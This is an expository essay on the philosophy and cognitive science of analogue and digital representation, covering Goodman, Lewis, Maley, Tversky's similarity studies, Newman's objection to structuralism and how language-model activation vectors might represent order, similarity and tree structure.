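# Analogue and digital representation in minds and neural networks

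## What makes a representation analogue or digital?

A representation is an item that stands for something else, as a map stands for a coastline, a numeral for a number, or the firing rate of a nerve cell for the loudness of a sound. Representations of quantities can be analogue or digital. In an analogue representation, an ordered magnitude, such as a length or a voltage, varies with the magnitude it represents. A digital representation consists of distinct symbols that a rule such as place value connects with the quantity, and a larger quantity need not have a larger symbol. Engineers apply the distinction to clocks, recordings and computers. Cognitive scientists use it to describe how people and animals represent number, distance and time. It also applies to artificial neural networks, whose inner states are long lists of numbers. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what exactly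 separates the two kinds, and the answer affects what would count as evidence that a mind or a network uses either one.

### Two thermometers

When the air warms from 19 to 20 degrees, the column in a liquid thermometer with one centimetre per degree rises by one centimetre. On an electronic thermometer with a two-digit display, both digits change, but the pattern "20" is no greater than the pattern "19". The number of lit segments doesn't consistently increase with temperature either, since an ordinary seven-segment display lights eight segments for "10" and only four for "11". The philosopher Corey Maley makes the same comparison with 33 and 34 degrees in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*. He adds that somebody could design digits that grow with the number, though digital representation doesn't require this.

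The column and the lit display are vehicles, the physical items that represent. Both represent a temperature of 20 degrees, which is their content. They differ in format, which is how vehicles are organised to carry content. Format matters because it determines what a person or a machine can do with the vehicles directly. A person with two liquid columns can find the hotter of two rooms by standing the columns side by side and seeing which is taller. With two displays, the person has to compare the tens and then, if the tens match, the ones. As Maley points out, an analogue computer that represents 29 by 29 volts can add two numbers by adding two voltages, whereas a digital computer has to add numerals place by place, as children learn at school.

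Neither the vehicle nor the content of a representation determines by itself whether it is analogue or digital. A clock with hands and a digital clock represent the same times of day in different formats. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) describes a spy who taps out Morse code on a desk and a geologist who taps on a desk to show a pattern of seismic waves. The two series of taps could be indistinguishable, but only the geologist's would be analogue.

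### Goodman's density and Lewis's pellets

Nelson Goodman opened the philosophical debate in *Languages of Art* (1968) by asking how finely the marks in a scheme can differ. He called analogue schemes dense, meaning that between any two marks that are not copies of each other there could always be a third that is a copy of neither, and the numbers they represent are packed in the same way. For example, there is always another height between any two heights of mercury. He called digital schemes differentiated, meaning that for any mark, it is possible in theory to determine which other marks are copies of it and which number they all represent. A digital display has no mark between "19" and "20", and a faint or flickering 9 is still a 9. Goodman's account captures this tolerance well, and the tolerance is a large part of why people can copy digital records without loss.

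In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis agreed that digital representation is differentiated but denied that analogue representation has to be dense. One of his counterexamples is a variable resistor in an analogue computer, where a setting of 137 ohms represents the number 137. The resistor might have a contact that slides smoothly along a wire, or a switch with a great many positions, each of which brings a certain number of one-ohm resistors into the circuit. The switch can't be set between two neighbouring positions, so its settings are not dense, but engineers would call the computer analogue in either case.

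His other counterexample is a device that multiplies. Container X holds *x* grams of some fluid, Y holds *y* grams, W holds a large supply, and Z is empty. X drains into a wastebasket at a constant rate, while W drains into Z at a rate proportional to the amount in Y. Both valves open together, and the one on W closes as soon as X is empty. W has then drained for a time proportional to *x* at a rate proportional to *y*, so Z holds *xy* grams. For example, if X starts with 3 grams and loses one gram a second, and Y holds 17 grams, W loses 17 grams a second for three seconds and Z ends up with 51 grams. With a liquid in the containers, the representation is dense, or nearly so, since liquids consist of molecules. With one-gram metal pellets, it is as differentiated as any digital circuit. Lewis argues that replacing the liquid with pellets does not turn an analogue computer into a digital one.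 He acknowledges that his examples refute Goodman only if one accepts them as analogue, and not everyone has.

Lewis then needed a definition of his own. It is common to say that analogue representation uses physical magnitudes, but he showed that this excludes nothing. Suppose a computer has 36 pairs of wires, and let *d*ᵢ be 1 if the voltage across pair *i* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The quantity

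V = *d*₀·2⁰ + *d*₁·2¹ + … + *d*₃₅·2³⁵

is a physical magnitude too, because the language of physics includes arithmetic. Yet a machine that represents numbers by V is a textbook digital machine. Lewis therefore restricted analogue representation to magnitudes that are "primitive" or "almost primitive": those that a good formulation of physics would take as basic, like voltage, or could define very simply from basic ones, like resistance rounded to the nearest ohm. He admitted that this is vague, and thought that only a better understanding of what makes a formulation good would sharpen it.

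Lewis defines the digital more exactly. He starts with a basic magnitude whose range is divided into a few steps, as when a voltage counts as 0 or 1, and which stays clear of the boundaries between steps. Several of these magnitudes are then combined by arithmetic, and a representation is digital if it represents numbers by the result. A car's odometer qualifies, with ten steps in the angle of each wheel. V also qualifies, and it shows the advantage of combining magnitudes, because 36 two-valued parts have about 69 billion combinations, and a single voltage would need 69 billion distinguishable levels to match them. On Lewis's account, digital representation therefore requires combined parts as well as separate steps, which distinguishes it from a rounded-off length or weight.

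### The ticking hand

Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, built on Lewis by treating "analogue or digital" and "continuous or discrete" as separate distinctions, and has since refined the definition of the analogue several times. In 2026 Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, set out three conditions. A representation R of a quantity Q is analogue, with resolution *r*, if:

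1. R has some property P whose amount specifies the amount of Q;
2. the amount of P is a monotonic function of the amount of Q, and this function is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves a relation (here the order from less to more) and may send several items to one;
3. an increase or decrease in P reflects an increase or decrease in Q, but a change in Q shows up in P only if it is greater than *r*.

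In the thermometer, P is the height of the column and Q is the temperature. "Monotonic" means that as the temperature goes up, the column never goes down. An earlier version, in *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020), also covers instruments that run the other way, with a column that shrinks as the air warms. The many-to-one mapping allows for instruments that move in steps. A column that can stand only at whole centimetres from 0 to 100 has 101 possible heights, and there are far more temperatures than that, so a one-to-one mapping (an isomorphism) is impossible.

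The third condition allows an analogue representation to change in discrete steps, as the second hand of a watch does when it ticks once a second. The hand has sixty positions. If it has moved, time has passed, but most of a second can pass without the hand moving. (This requires a charitable reading of the condition, with the change in Q measured from the previous tick, because a hand that is about to tick will move after another hundredth of a second.) The angle of the hand still grows with the time elapsed, as it does in a watch whose hand sweeps smoothly, so both watches are analogue. A digital clock may also change once a second, but no quantity on its face has to grow with the hour. When it goes from 09:59 to 10:00, for example, one digit rises and three fall.

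John Haugeland, who defended a version of Goodman's view, rejected this kind of case. He said a stepped device like Lewis's resistor is as digital as a stack of silver dollars, even if a croupier counts the stack by its height. Maley replies with examples from the history of computing. Analogue computers of the mid-twentieth century contained components that jumped between fixed voltages, including a rotating arm that broke contact with one wire before touching the next. If the output fell from 9.6 volts to 7.5, the number it represented fell from 9.6 to 7.5. Engineers could connect such a component straight to the smooth parts of the machine. A digital component needed a converter, which would take in seven volts and put out four separate voltages for the binary numeral 0111. This engineering practice seems to me the best evidence in the dispute, because it depended on which parts could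 work together and not on what anyone called them.

A continuous representation need not be analogue either. Lee and colleagues imagine a map that uses infinitely many shades of red for infinitely many population densities, with the pairs assigned at random. One shade stands for 670 people per square kilometre, a barely darker one for 11, and a shade between them for 927. The scheme is dense in Goodman's sense, but a reader can learn nothing about the populations from the relations between the shades. They add, in Goodman's favour, that nobody could use such a map, because the slightest misjudgement of a shade might lead to a wildly wrong density. Dense schemes that people can read preserve order, which is why density and analogue representation so often occur together.

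A representation can also be both analogue and digital, or neither. Maley counts a row of four strokes for the number four as analogue because the row grows with the number, and as digital, though only in a degenerate sense, because the strokes are a numeral in base one. Lewis describes a contrived sum of logarithms and hyperbolic sines of voltages that would represent numbers in neither way.

### Rules of interpretation

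Lewis and Maley identify analogue representation by magnitudes and how they vary together. Lee and colleagues identify it by the interpretation function, which maps each vehicle to its content, and especially by the rule that function follows. They contrast analogue representation with "symbolic" representation, a wider class than the digital that includes words and traffic lights. Their central example is a pair of maps, each with 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. One map uses a single rule that darker means denser. The other uses a list that assigns each shade its density separately, and these assignments happen to match those of the first map. Every shade has the same content on both maps, but Lee and colleagues hold that only the map with the general rule is analogue. Both maps meet Maley's conditions, read literally, since darkness rises with density on each.

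They also make being analogue a matter of degree, with three measures. Mirroring is the largest share of a system in which vehicles and contents match perfectly in structure. A map with 100 shades on which only the two darkest are swapped scores 99 out of 100, because removing either one leaves the rest in the right order. Purity measures how far the differences between vehicles are differences in structure. Suppose ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes for three bands of population. Only the sizes have an order that matters, so the purity is 3/(3 + 10), or 3/13. Mass is the number of structurally distinct positions, so a heat map with 1,000 colours has a hundred times the mass of one with ten. A single yes-or-no verdict on the letter system would hide that size represents population in an analogue way while the choice of letter represents the city symbolically.

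Lee and colleagues also object that magnitudes are too narrow a basis, since a colour photograph represents hues by hues, and no hue is greater than another. However, their disagreement with Maley about whether the match must be perfect is smaller than it first appears. Maley criticises them for demanding a one-to-one mapping, which a ticking hand cannot provide if time is continuous, but then allows that each position of the hand could represent a whole interval of time. This would map sixty positions one-to-one onto sixty intervals.

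The appeal to rules is harder to apply where there is no designer. A mapmaker can print a key that shows whether the map uses a general rule or a list, but nobody has written one for a brain or a trained network. Lee and colleagues also stay largely neutral on what rules are. An investigator who finds ordered vehicles paired with ordered contents would need further evidence, presumably about how the system uses the vehicles, to tell Lee and colleagues' two maps apart.

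All of these accounts also depend on some view of which orderings count. A thermometer could represent 0, 1 and 2 degrees with columns of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres, and one could invent a relation between heights that puts them in that sequence. The mapping preserves the invented relation, but Maley denies that it is analogue because it ignores the ordinary order of lengths. Lewis's restriction to "primitive" magnitudes also excludes contrived quantities. Lee and colleagues consider a similar restriction to natural relations. They also consider accepting the thermometer as analogue and attributing the sense that it is not to human habits of perception, but they do not choose between the two options.

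### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A program first cuts the text into a string of distinct symbols called tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list of many thousands. Each token has an identification number, but the number is only a label, like the number on a footballer's shirt, so a higher number does not mean that the token stands for something larger.

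The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a series of layers, or stages of calculation. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and produces a new list for each position, which becomes the next layer's input. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the quantities that govern these calculations to improve the model's predictions.

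Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. One can plot a vector of two numbers as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first number as the distance across and the second as the distance up. A vector of three numbers gives a point in a room. Nobody can draw the space for several thousand numbers, but one can still calculate the distance and direction from one point to another in the same way. The words "nineteen" and "twenty" each produce such a point at every layer. The points can shift by very small amounts, even though the hardware stores their coordinates in binary digits, so they could in principle represent a quantity as the height of a column does. They could equally serve as arbitrary labels, like the shades on the map with the list.

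## Which relations can be represented by relations?

If the points for "nineteen" and "twenty" in a network are more than arbitrary labels, some relation between them, such as their distance or direction, must represent a relation between the numbers. Similarly, the relation between the heights of the columns in two liquid thermometers represents the relation between the temperatures of two rooms. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) applied the same idea to sentences.

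### Names in relation

A statement that one thing stands in some relation to another, such as "Ana is taller than Ben", has the logical form *aRb*, where *a* and *b* are names and R is the relation. Wittgenstein thought that a fact about the two names represents the relation, rather than the sentence being a string of three labels for Ana, Ben and being taller: "That 'a' stands in a certain relation to 'b' says that aRb." In English, the fact is that "Ana" comes before the words "is taller than" and "Ben" comes after them. He suggested imagining a sentence made of tables, chairs and books, whose positions would express its sense.

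Wittgenstein's "certain relation" could be any relation. To represent that Ana is taller than Ben, someone could stack Ana's chair on Ben's, or write Ana's name to the left of a verb and Ben's to the right. If Ben's chair is in turn above Cara's, then Ana's is automatically above Cara's too. But someone who writes "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cara" still has to write "Ana is taller than Cara" separately.

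In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978), the psychologist Stephen Palmer called the first kind of representation intrinsic and the second extrinsic. In an intrinsic representation, the representing relation has the same built-in constraints as the relation it represents. For example, "taller than" is transitive, meaning that if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, Ana must be taller than Cara. It is also asymmetric, since Ana and Ben can't each be taller than the other. "Higher up than" has both properties, so the stack of chairs is intrinsic. Arrows drawn from taller people to shorter ones are extrinsic, because arrows can also be drawn in a circle, and the person drawing them has to follow a rule to avoid this.

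### Five people in order of height

Sloman's *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1971) draws a related distinction between analogical and Fregean representation. In an analogical representation, the properties and relations of the parts stand for properties and relations of the parts of another thing. Maps and scale models are largely analogical. The term is wider than "analogue", since it includes perspective drawings, in which being higher on the paper can represent being higher, farther away or nearer, depending on whether the drawing shows a wall, a floor or a ceiling.

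In a Fregean representation, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, the only relation between the parts is that a function sign applies to another sign. In "the brother of the wife of Tom", "the wife of" applies to "Tom", and "the brother of" applies to the result. Tom's name is part of the phrase even though Tom is not part of the man it refers to, and the phrase's structure matches the steps for finding that man.

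Suppose that Ana is the tallest of five people, followed by Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli. One way to record this is to put five dots on a vertical line, with Ana's at the top. Another is to write four sentences:

1. Ana is taller than Ben.
2. Ben is taller than Cara.
3. Cara is taller than Dev.
4. Dev is taller than Eli.

The sentences come with a rule of transitivity: if *x* is taller than *y*, and *y* is taller than *z*, then *x* is taller than *z*.

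Five people make ten pairs. On the line, a reader can compare any pair by seeing which dot is higher, and comparing Ana with Eli takes no more steps than comparing Ana with Ben. The sentences give only four of the pairs directly. A reader gets Ana–Cara, Ben–Dev and Cara–Eli by applying the rule once, Ana–Dev and Ben–Eli by applying it twice, and Ana–Eli by applying it three times. Whoever drew the line did not have to work out the ten facts either, because "higher up than" is already transitive, so putting a dot in its place fixes its relation to every other dot.

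The line is also easy to correct. Sloman points out that each dot on a map gives access to all the relations of one town, and that moving the dot changes them together. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, discuss baboon troops in which families of females are ranked, as are the females within each family. The baboons keep track of both rankings, and seem surprised when experimenters play recordings in which a low-ranking female challenges a higher-ranking one. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed that they represent these ranks in something like a tree diagram, in which moving one animal changes all its relations at once. If they used a separate sentence for each relation, they would have to change many sentences.

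A diagram is both quick to read and easy to correct. Its advantage over a list of sentences depends on which sentences the list contains. If they link only neighbours in a single order, as in the list above, moving one individual takes at most three deletions and three additions, however large the group, but a reader has to apply the rule repeatedly to compare individuals who are far apart. A list of every pair needs no such inference, but it may need dozens of corrections when one animal falls in rank.

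The line has a corresponding weakness, in that it can't leave an order open. Suppose nobody knows whether Ben or Cara is taller. Five sentences can record everything else: Ana is taller than Ben, Ana is taller than Cara, Ben is taller than Dev, Cara is taller than Dev, and Dev is taller than Eli. With the rule, they settle nine of the ten pairs and leave only Ben and Cara open. On the line, Ben's dot has to be above Cara's, below it or level with it, and each of these is a claim about their heights. One could draw a question mark beside the two dots, or a separate line for each possibility, but the reader would then need an extra convention.

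The spaces between the dots raise a similar problem. If Ana's dot is far above Ben's, a reader might conclude that she is much taller. Palmer therefore required any description of a representation to specify which aspects of the vehicles represent something, and which aspects of the world they represent. LearnLab's *External representations*, a wiki page on his scheme, gives the example of a weather map that uses colours to represent temperatures and may show states but not cities.

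A second dimension can leave the order of Ben and Cara open. Suppose Ana is at (4, 4), Ben at (2, 3), Cara at (3, 2), Dev at (1, 1) and Eli at (0, 0), and one person counts as certainly taller than another if both coordinates are larger. Then neither Ben nor Cara is certainly taller than the other, and the other nine pairs are ordered correctly. But the positions now represent a different relation, "certainly taller than", and they represent it as definitely as the line represented height.

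Sentences can also contradict each other, as "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ana" do, but no arrangement of dots on a line puts each of two dots above the other. Sloman counts this as an advantage of analogical systems. Pictures of impossible objects exist, but they are harder to find than descriptions of them, so a person or machine using pictures to search through possible arrangements is likely to waste less time on impossible ones.

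### Similarity as distance

People can be ordered by height, but shapes differ in too many ways to be put in a single order. People can still judge how similar two shapes are, and Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), argued that we should look for a match between mind and world in these similarities. If a square is more like a rectangle than like a star, the representation of the square should be more like that of the rectangle than like that of the star. They called this a second-order isomorphism because it matches relations between representations with relations between objects. It does not require any single representation to resemble its object, so the representation of a square need not be square.

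Shepard and Chipman asked people to rank all 105 pairs of 15 US states by similarity of shape, once from the names alone and once from outline drawings. The two rankings largely agreed, so memory had mostly preserved the similarity relations that people saw in the drawings. This doesn't establish that the memories were picture-like, because somebody who had memorised a description of each state, such as "almost rectangular" or "long and thin", might produce similar rankings.

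In *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision*, Cutzu and Edelman (1996) could measure the relations between shapes independently of how similar people found them, because they generated the shapes from numerical settings. They chose settings that formed a simple pattern, such as a triangle or a square, when plotted as points. They then arranged the shapes on a plane, placing shapes closer together if people found them more alike, and this arrangement closely resembled the original pattern.

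Representing similarity by distance brings in the constraints of distance. If *d*(a, b) is the distance from a to b, then:

- *d*(a, a) = 0, and no distance is smaller than this (minimality);
- *d*(a, b) = *d*(b, a) (symmetry);
- *d*(a, b) + *d*(b, c) ≥ *d*(a, c) (the triangle inequality), since a detour through b can't be shorter than the direct route.

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that human judgements of similarity do not obey these conditions. He took 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred when stating the similarity. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between groups.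 On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

A study of letters found the same asymmetry without asking anyone about similarity, which suggests that the asymmetry is not just a result of how people use the phrase "similar to". Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters on a screen, one after the other, and 32 people pressed a key to indicate whether they were identical. One letter was a standard that the person knew in advance. People mistook the other letter for the standard more often when the standard contained the other letter's shape, as E contains F (17.1 per cent of trials), than when the other letter contained the standard's shape (12.4 per cent). Tversky nevertheless accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

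He explained the asymmetry with a model that compares lists of features. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·*f*(shared features) − α·*f*(features of a only) − β·*f*(features of b only),

where *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People attend more to the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. Suppose that North Korea has distinctive features worth 2 and China has distinctive features worth 6, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The distinctive features then take 2 + 3 = 5 from the similarity of North Korea to China, and 6 + 1 = 7 from the similarity of China to North Korea.

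This model is less hostile to spatial representation than it looks. Let *f*(A) be the total prominence of a's features, and suppose that prominence adds up across features. Subtracting one direction from the other then gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × (*f*(B) − *f*(A)).

The asymmetry depends on only one number for each country, so we could keep a map of similarities by assigning each point a prominence and adding a correction for the direction of the comparison.

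The evidence against the triangle inequality was weaker. Tversky offered an example based on William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He said that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality. Ratings of dissimilarity have no natural zero, and adding a constant to them can remove a violation. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality because 1 + 1 is less than 5. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

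A test therefore needs an assumption about how similarity depends on distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used a law proposed by Shepard, in which similarity is *e*^(−distance). Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, so the triangle inequality becomes

Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C).

For example, if A and C each have a similarity of 0.8 to B, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.64. Yearsley and colleagues asked 431 people online to rate the similarity of items in 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things. For 4 of the country triplets and 10 of the others, people's ratings broke this limit significantly more often than the 25 per cent expected from random ratings. When the researchers left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the overall result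 for countries was no longer significant.

Yearsley and colleagues call their baseline conservative, but this is doubtful. If the true similarities of a triplet lay exactly on the limit, small random errors might push about half of the ratings over it. More than half of the participants violated the inequality on only two of the 40 triplets, razor–knife–fork (59 per cent) and feather–fur–bear (54 per cent). The study also selected triplets likely to produce violations. It supports the claim that people sometimes break the inequality, but it does not estimate how often they do so in general.

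Defenders of spatial models have replied that people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. If the first coordinate is location and the second is politics, we might place Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). The distance between Jamaica and Cuba is then zero on location alone, and the distance between Cuba and Russia is zero on politics alone, but Jamaica and Russia are √2 apart on both dimensions together. Each comparison uses a proper distance, but they don't all use the same one. Carol Krumhansl and Robert Nosofsky proposed models of this kind. Yearsley and colleagues object that neither model can predict which dimensions people will use, so both explain violations only after the fact. This is a fair criticism of the models as theories of human judgement, but it doesn't settle whether the underlying representations are spatial.

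### Direction and order

Distance alone can't represent "taller than", because Ana is as far from Ben as Ben is from Ana. Direction can. Choose one direction in the space, and measure how far along it one has to travel from Ben's point to Ana's, counting backward movement as negative. If **u** is a vector of length one in that direction, and **a** and **b** are the two points, this amount is **u**·(**a** − **b**). A positive result can represent that Ana is taller. Swapping the two people reverses the sign, which makes the relation asymmetric. It is also transitive, since

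**u**·(**a** − **c**) = **u**·(**a** − **b**) + **u**·(**b** − **c**),

and two positive numbers have a positive sum. The same set of points can therefore represent a symmetric relation by distance and an order by direction.

A representing relation has to have the right shape as well as a direction. A straight line does not suit relations that go round in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so no arrangement along a line can put every winner above its loser. But one can place rock, scissors and paper clockwise at equal intervals round a circle, so that each beats the next.

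With a sufficiently complicated rule, vectors can represent any relation among a finite number of things. One way is to give each thing its own dimension and make a table with a 1 for each pair that stands in the relation and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying the table by the vectors for two things picks out the entry for that pair. However, all the information about the relation is then in the table, and the vectors serve only as labels.

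### A tree in squared distances

A tree, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by branches so that there is exactly one route between any two of them. Family trees and the grammatical structures of sentences can take this form. The number of branches between two points is a natural measure of how closely related they are, but ordinary distances in space can't always match it. Suppose a mother has three children. Each child is one branch from her and two branches from each of the others. If the first two children are 2 apart in space and each is 1 from their mother, she must be exactly halfway between them. She must also be halfway between the first child and the third. But then the second and third children would be in the same place, however many dimensions the space has, when they should be 2 apart.

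Squared distances solve the problem. We can place the top of the tree at the origin and give each branch its own vector of length one, at right angles to all the others. The position of any point is the sum of the vectors on the route to it from the top. Subtracting one point's position from another's cancels the branches their routes share and leaves one vector, forwards or backwards, for each branch on the route between them. Since these vectors are at right angles, the squared distance is, by Pythagoras' theorem, 1² + 1² + …, with one term for each branch, which equals the number of branches between the points.

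Suppose a grandmother is at (0, 0, 0), her two daughters are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first daughter's child is at (1, 0, 1). The difference between the child's position and its aunt's is (1, −1, 1), so the squared distance between them is 3. The path between them in the family tree also has three branches: child to mother, mother to grandmother, and grandmother to aunt.

This method needs as many dimensions as there are branches, so a tree of 20 points needs 19. An activation vector with several thousand numbers has room for many such trees, and researchers have looked for the syntax trees of sentences in the squared distances between language models' activation vectors. The distances between points don't determine which of two neighbours is the parent, but the squared lengths of their vectors do, because a point's squared length equals the number of generations between it and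 the top. The order of the children isn't represented, and would need a further direction.

### Negation, generality and roles

Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, gives the example of a picture of John with blond hair. The picture rules out red hair, but it doesn't represent merely that his hair isn't red, which would leave brown, black and every other colour open. The line of heights has the same limitation. It can show that Ben is shorter than Ana or level with her, but not simply that he isn't taller. Turning a point to the opposite side of the origin resembles negation in that doing it twice restores the original. It differs because the result is another definite position, whereas a negation excludes one possibility and leaves the rest open. Wittgenstein also noticed that two negations cancel out, and concluded that "not"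 does not stand for anything in reality. What he called his fundamental thought was that words like this do not represent.

Words such as "all" and "some" cause related difficulties. Kozak concludes that images can't express generality, because a mental image of an artist who is also a beekeeper and a chemist fits both "some artists are chemists" and "all artists are chemists". This conclusion is too strong if it covers diagrams. Sloman describes a diagram in which each circle stands for everyone of a certain kind in a room. If the circle for men lies inside the circle for students, which doesn't touch the circle for redheads, the circle for men can't touch the circle for redheads either. A diagram that represents "all the men are students" and "no students are redheads" therefore also represents "no men are redheads" without inference, just as the line represents the ten pairs.

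The circles work because "all the men are students" is a relation between two groups. They cannot distinguish "everyone admires someone" from "there is someone whom everyone admires". If Ana admires Ben, Ben admires Cara and Cara admires Ana, the first statement is true of the three and the second is false. This case can be drawn with arrows, but the drawing shows only one of the many arrangements in which the first statement is true. *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* diagnoses the problem. Marking a formula as general would not show which part of it was general. Marking that part would not show how far the generality extended, and putting the same mark in several places would not show which places had to be filled by the same thing. A notation for generality needs enough distinct parts to show all three.

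"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differ only in who has which role. A system that represented each by bringing the points for John, Mary and love close together could not distinguish them. Nor could one that added the three vectors, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. An arrow from John's point to Mary's has a direction, but if the points are fixed, that arrow exists whether or not he loves her, and would be the same for "John pities Mary". This problem doesn't arise for height, because one quantity for each person determines who is taller than whom. No such quantity determines who loves whom, so the system needs a separate vehicle for each fact, with a way of marking the lover and the loved.

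English uses word order to show who loves whom, and the same names can change places. Kozak follows the philosopher Gareth Evans in treating this ability to recombine parts as essential to thought. Evans held that anyone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is sad must also be able to think that Mary is happy and that John is sad. A network could do something similar by binding each name to a role, for instance by reserving different coordinates for the lover and the loved.

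Sloman regarded this freedom as the great advantage of Fregean systems. The same rules of grammar and logic apply to politics, chemistry and music, whereas devising one two-dimensional diagram for all three would be difficult or impossible. But because the rules don't exploit the structure of any particular subject, a reasoner needs extra methods to find the useful consequences efficiently. In *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975), he still thought the distinction was important, though perhaps less so for the problems AI researchers then faced. He had also observed that the two kinds of representation can be combined. In the written list "Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Eli", each name is an arbitrary symbol, but the order of the names represents the order of the people's heights.

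## When does a matching structure count as a representation?

The list "Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Eli" names five people in order of height. Its order also matches that of the five planets nearest the Sun, but the list doesn't represent planets. Philosophers call a set of vehicles a structural representation when a relation between the vehicles represents a relation between the things they stand for. A match between the two relations isn't enough for this, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

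### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would be hardly any knowledge at all. On his definition, two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of the first stand in a relation R exactly when their partners stand in a relation S. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group, and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other, has the same structure as the group.

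Suppose that Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cara, Cara knows Dev and Dev knows Ana, and that the other two pairs are strangers. Four coins in a pocket seem to have nothing in common with these people. But we can pair each person *x* with a coin *f*(*x*) and define a relation S between coins by the rule

S(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) if and only if R(*x*, *y*),

where R is "knows". The coins now have the same structure as the group. The procedure doesn't depend on any feature of coins or of acquaintance, so it works for any relation and any objects, provided that the numbers match. Somebody who learns that the coins have this structure under some relation or other learns only that there are four of them. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation.

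Newman considered and rejected the objection that S is only a list of pairs, not a real relation between coins. Suppose four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure links *a* to each of the others but does not link the others to one another. A list of pairs would produce this structure, but so does the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is not a list. Russell would have to exclude such relations as unimportant, but Newman saw no way to judge a relation's importance when all we know about it is which things it connects.

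### The scrambled thermometer

Maley imagines a thermometer whose column is 12, 44 and 5 centimetres long at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The mapping from temperatures to lengths is also a homomorphism if we invent an order that puts 12 before 44 and both before 5. In the ordinary order of lengths, the mapping preserves only one of the three pairs, because 12 is less than 44 but both are greater than 5.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the instrument. If one room is at 0 degrees and another at 2, the taller column is in the colder room, so a person who compares the heights will think the colder room is warmer. To tell which room is warmer, the person needs the table of heights, and the table doesn't indicate how tall the column will be at 3 degrees.

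The remedy is to allow only the ordinary order, which magnitudes have on their own, or "for free", as Maley puts it in *Structural and Analog Representation*. This is a reasonable answer to Newman, whose complaint about importance concerned relations we know nothing else about. But we can measure columns of liquid and know which of two is longer before anyone pairs them with temperatures.

The remedy is weaker when an observer has many magnitudes to choose from. Three objects can be ordered in six ways, so a magnitude unrelated to temperature has a one in six chance of ordering three vehicles correctly. Among 600 such magnitudes, about 100 would do so. Ten objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a chance match is very unlikely unless the observer can construct magnitudes at will.

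An observer can put activation vectors in many different orders by choosing a direction and measuring how far along it each point lies. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their positions are proportional to 0, 1 and 2 along the direction (1, 2), and to 0, 2 and 1 along (2, 1). Other directions give the remaining four orders. Ten points that span nine dimensions can likewise be put in any order, and a network layer often has thousands of dimensions. An order found by searching through directions is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that order, unless it also holds for points that were not used in the search.

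Maley accepts that a genuine match of magnitudes isn't enough to make something a representation. The temperature of the Nikola Tesla statue in his office presumably rises and falls with that of the air, but the statue doesn't represent the air's temperature. Maley takes it as given that something is a representation and uses his account only to determine what kind it is.

### Exploitation

The other common remedy is to require that the system exploit the match. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes one version from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which some component of the system must respond to the relation between the vehicles, and this must help explain how the system succeeds at a task. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, state the requirement in causal terms, using James Woodward's theory that X causes Y if, in some circumstances,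 changing X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the vehicles' structure matches that of what they represent, and Y is how well the system performs. The system exploits the match if a closer match would improve its performance and a looser one would harm it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect this to hold only within limits, since a map with too much detail takes too long to use.

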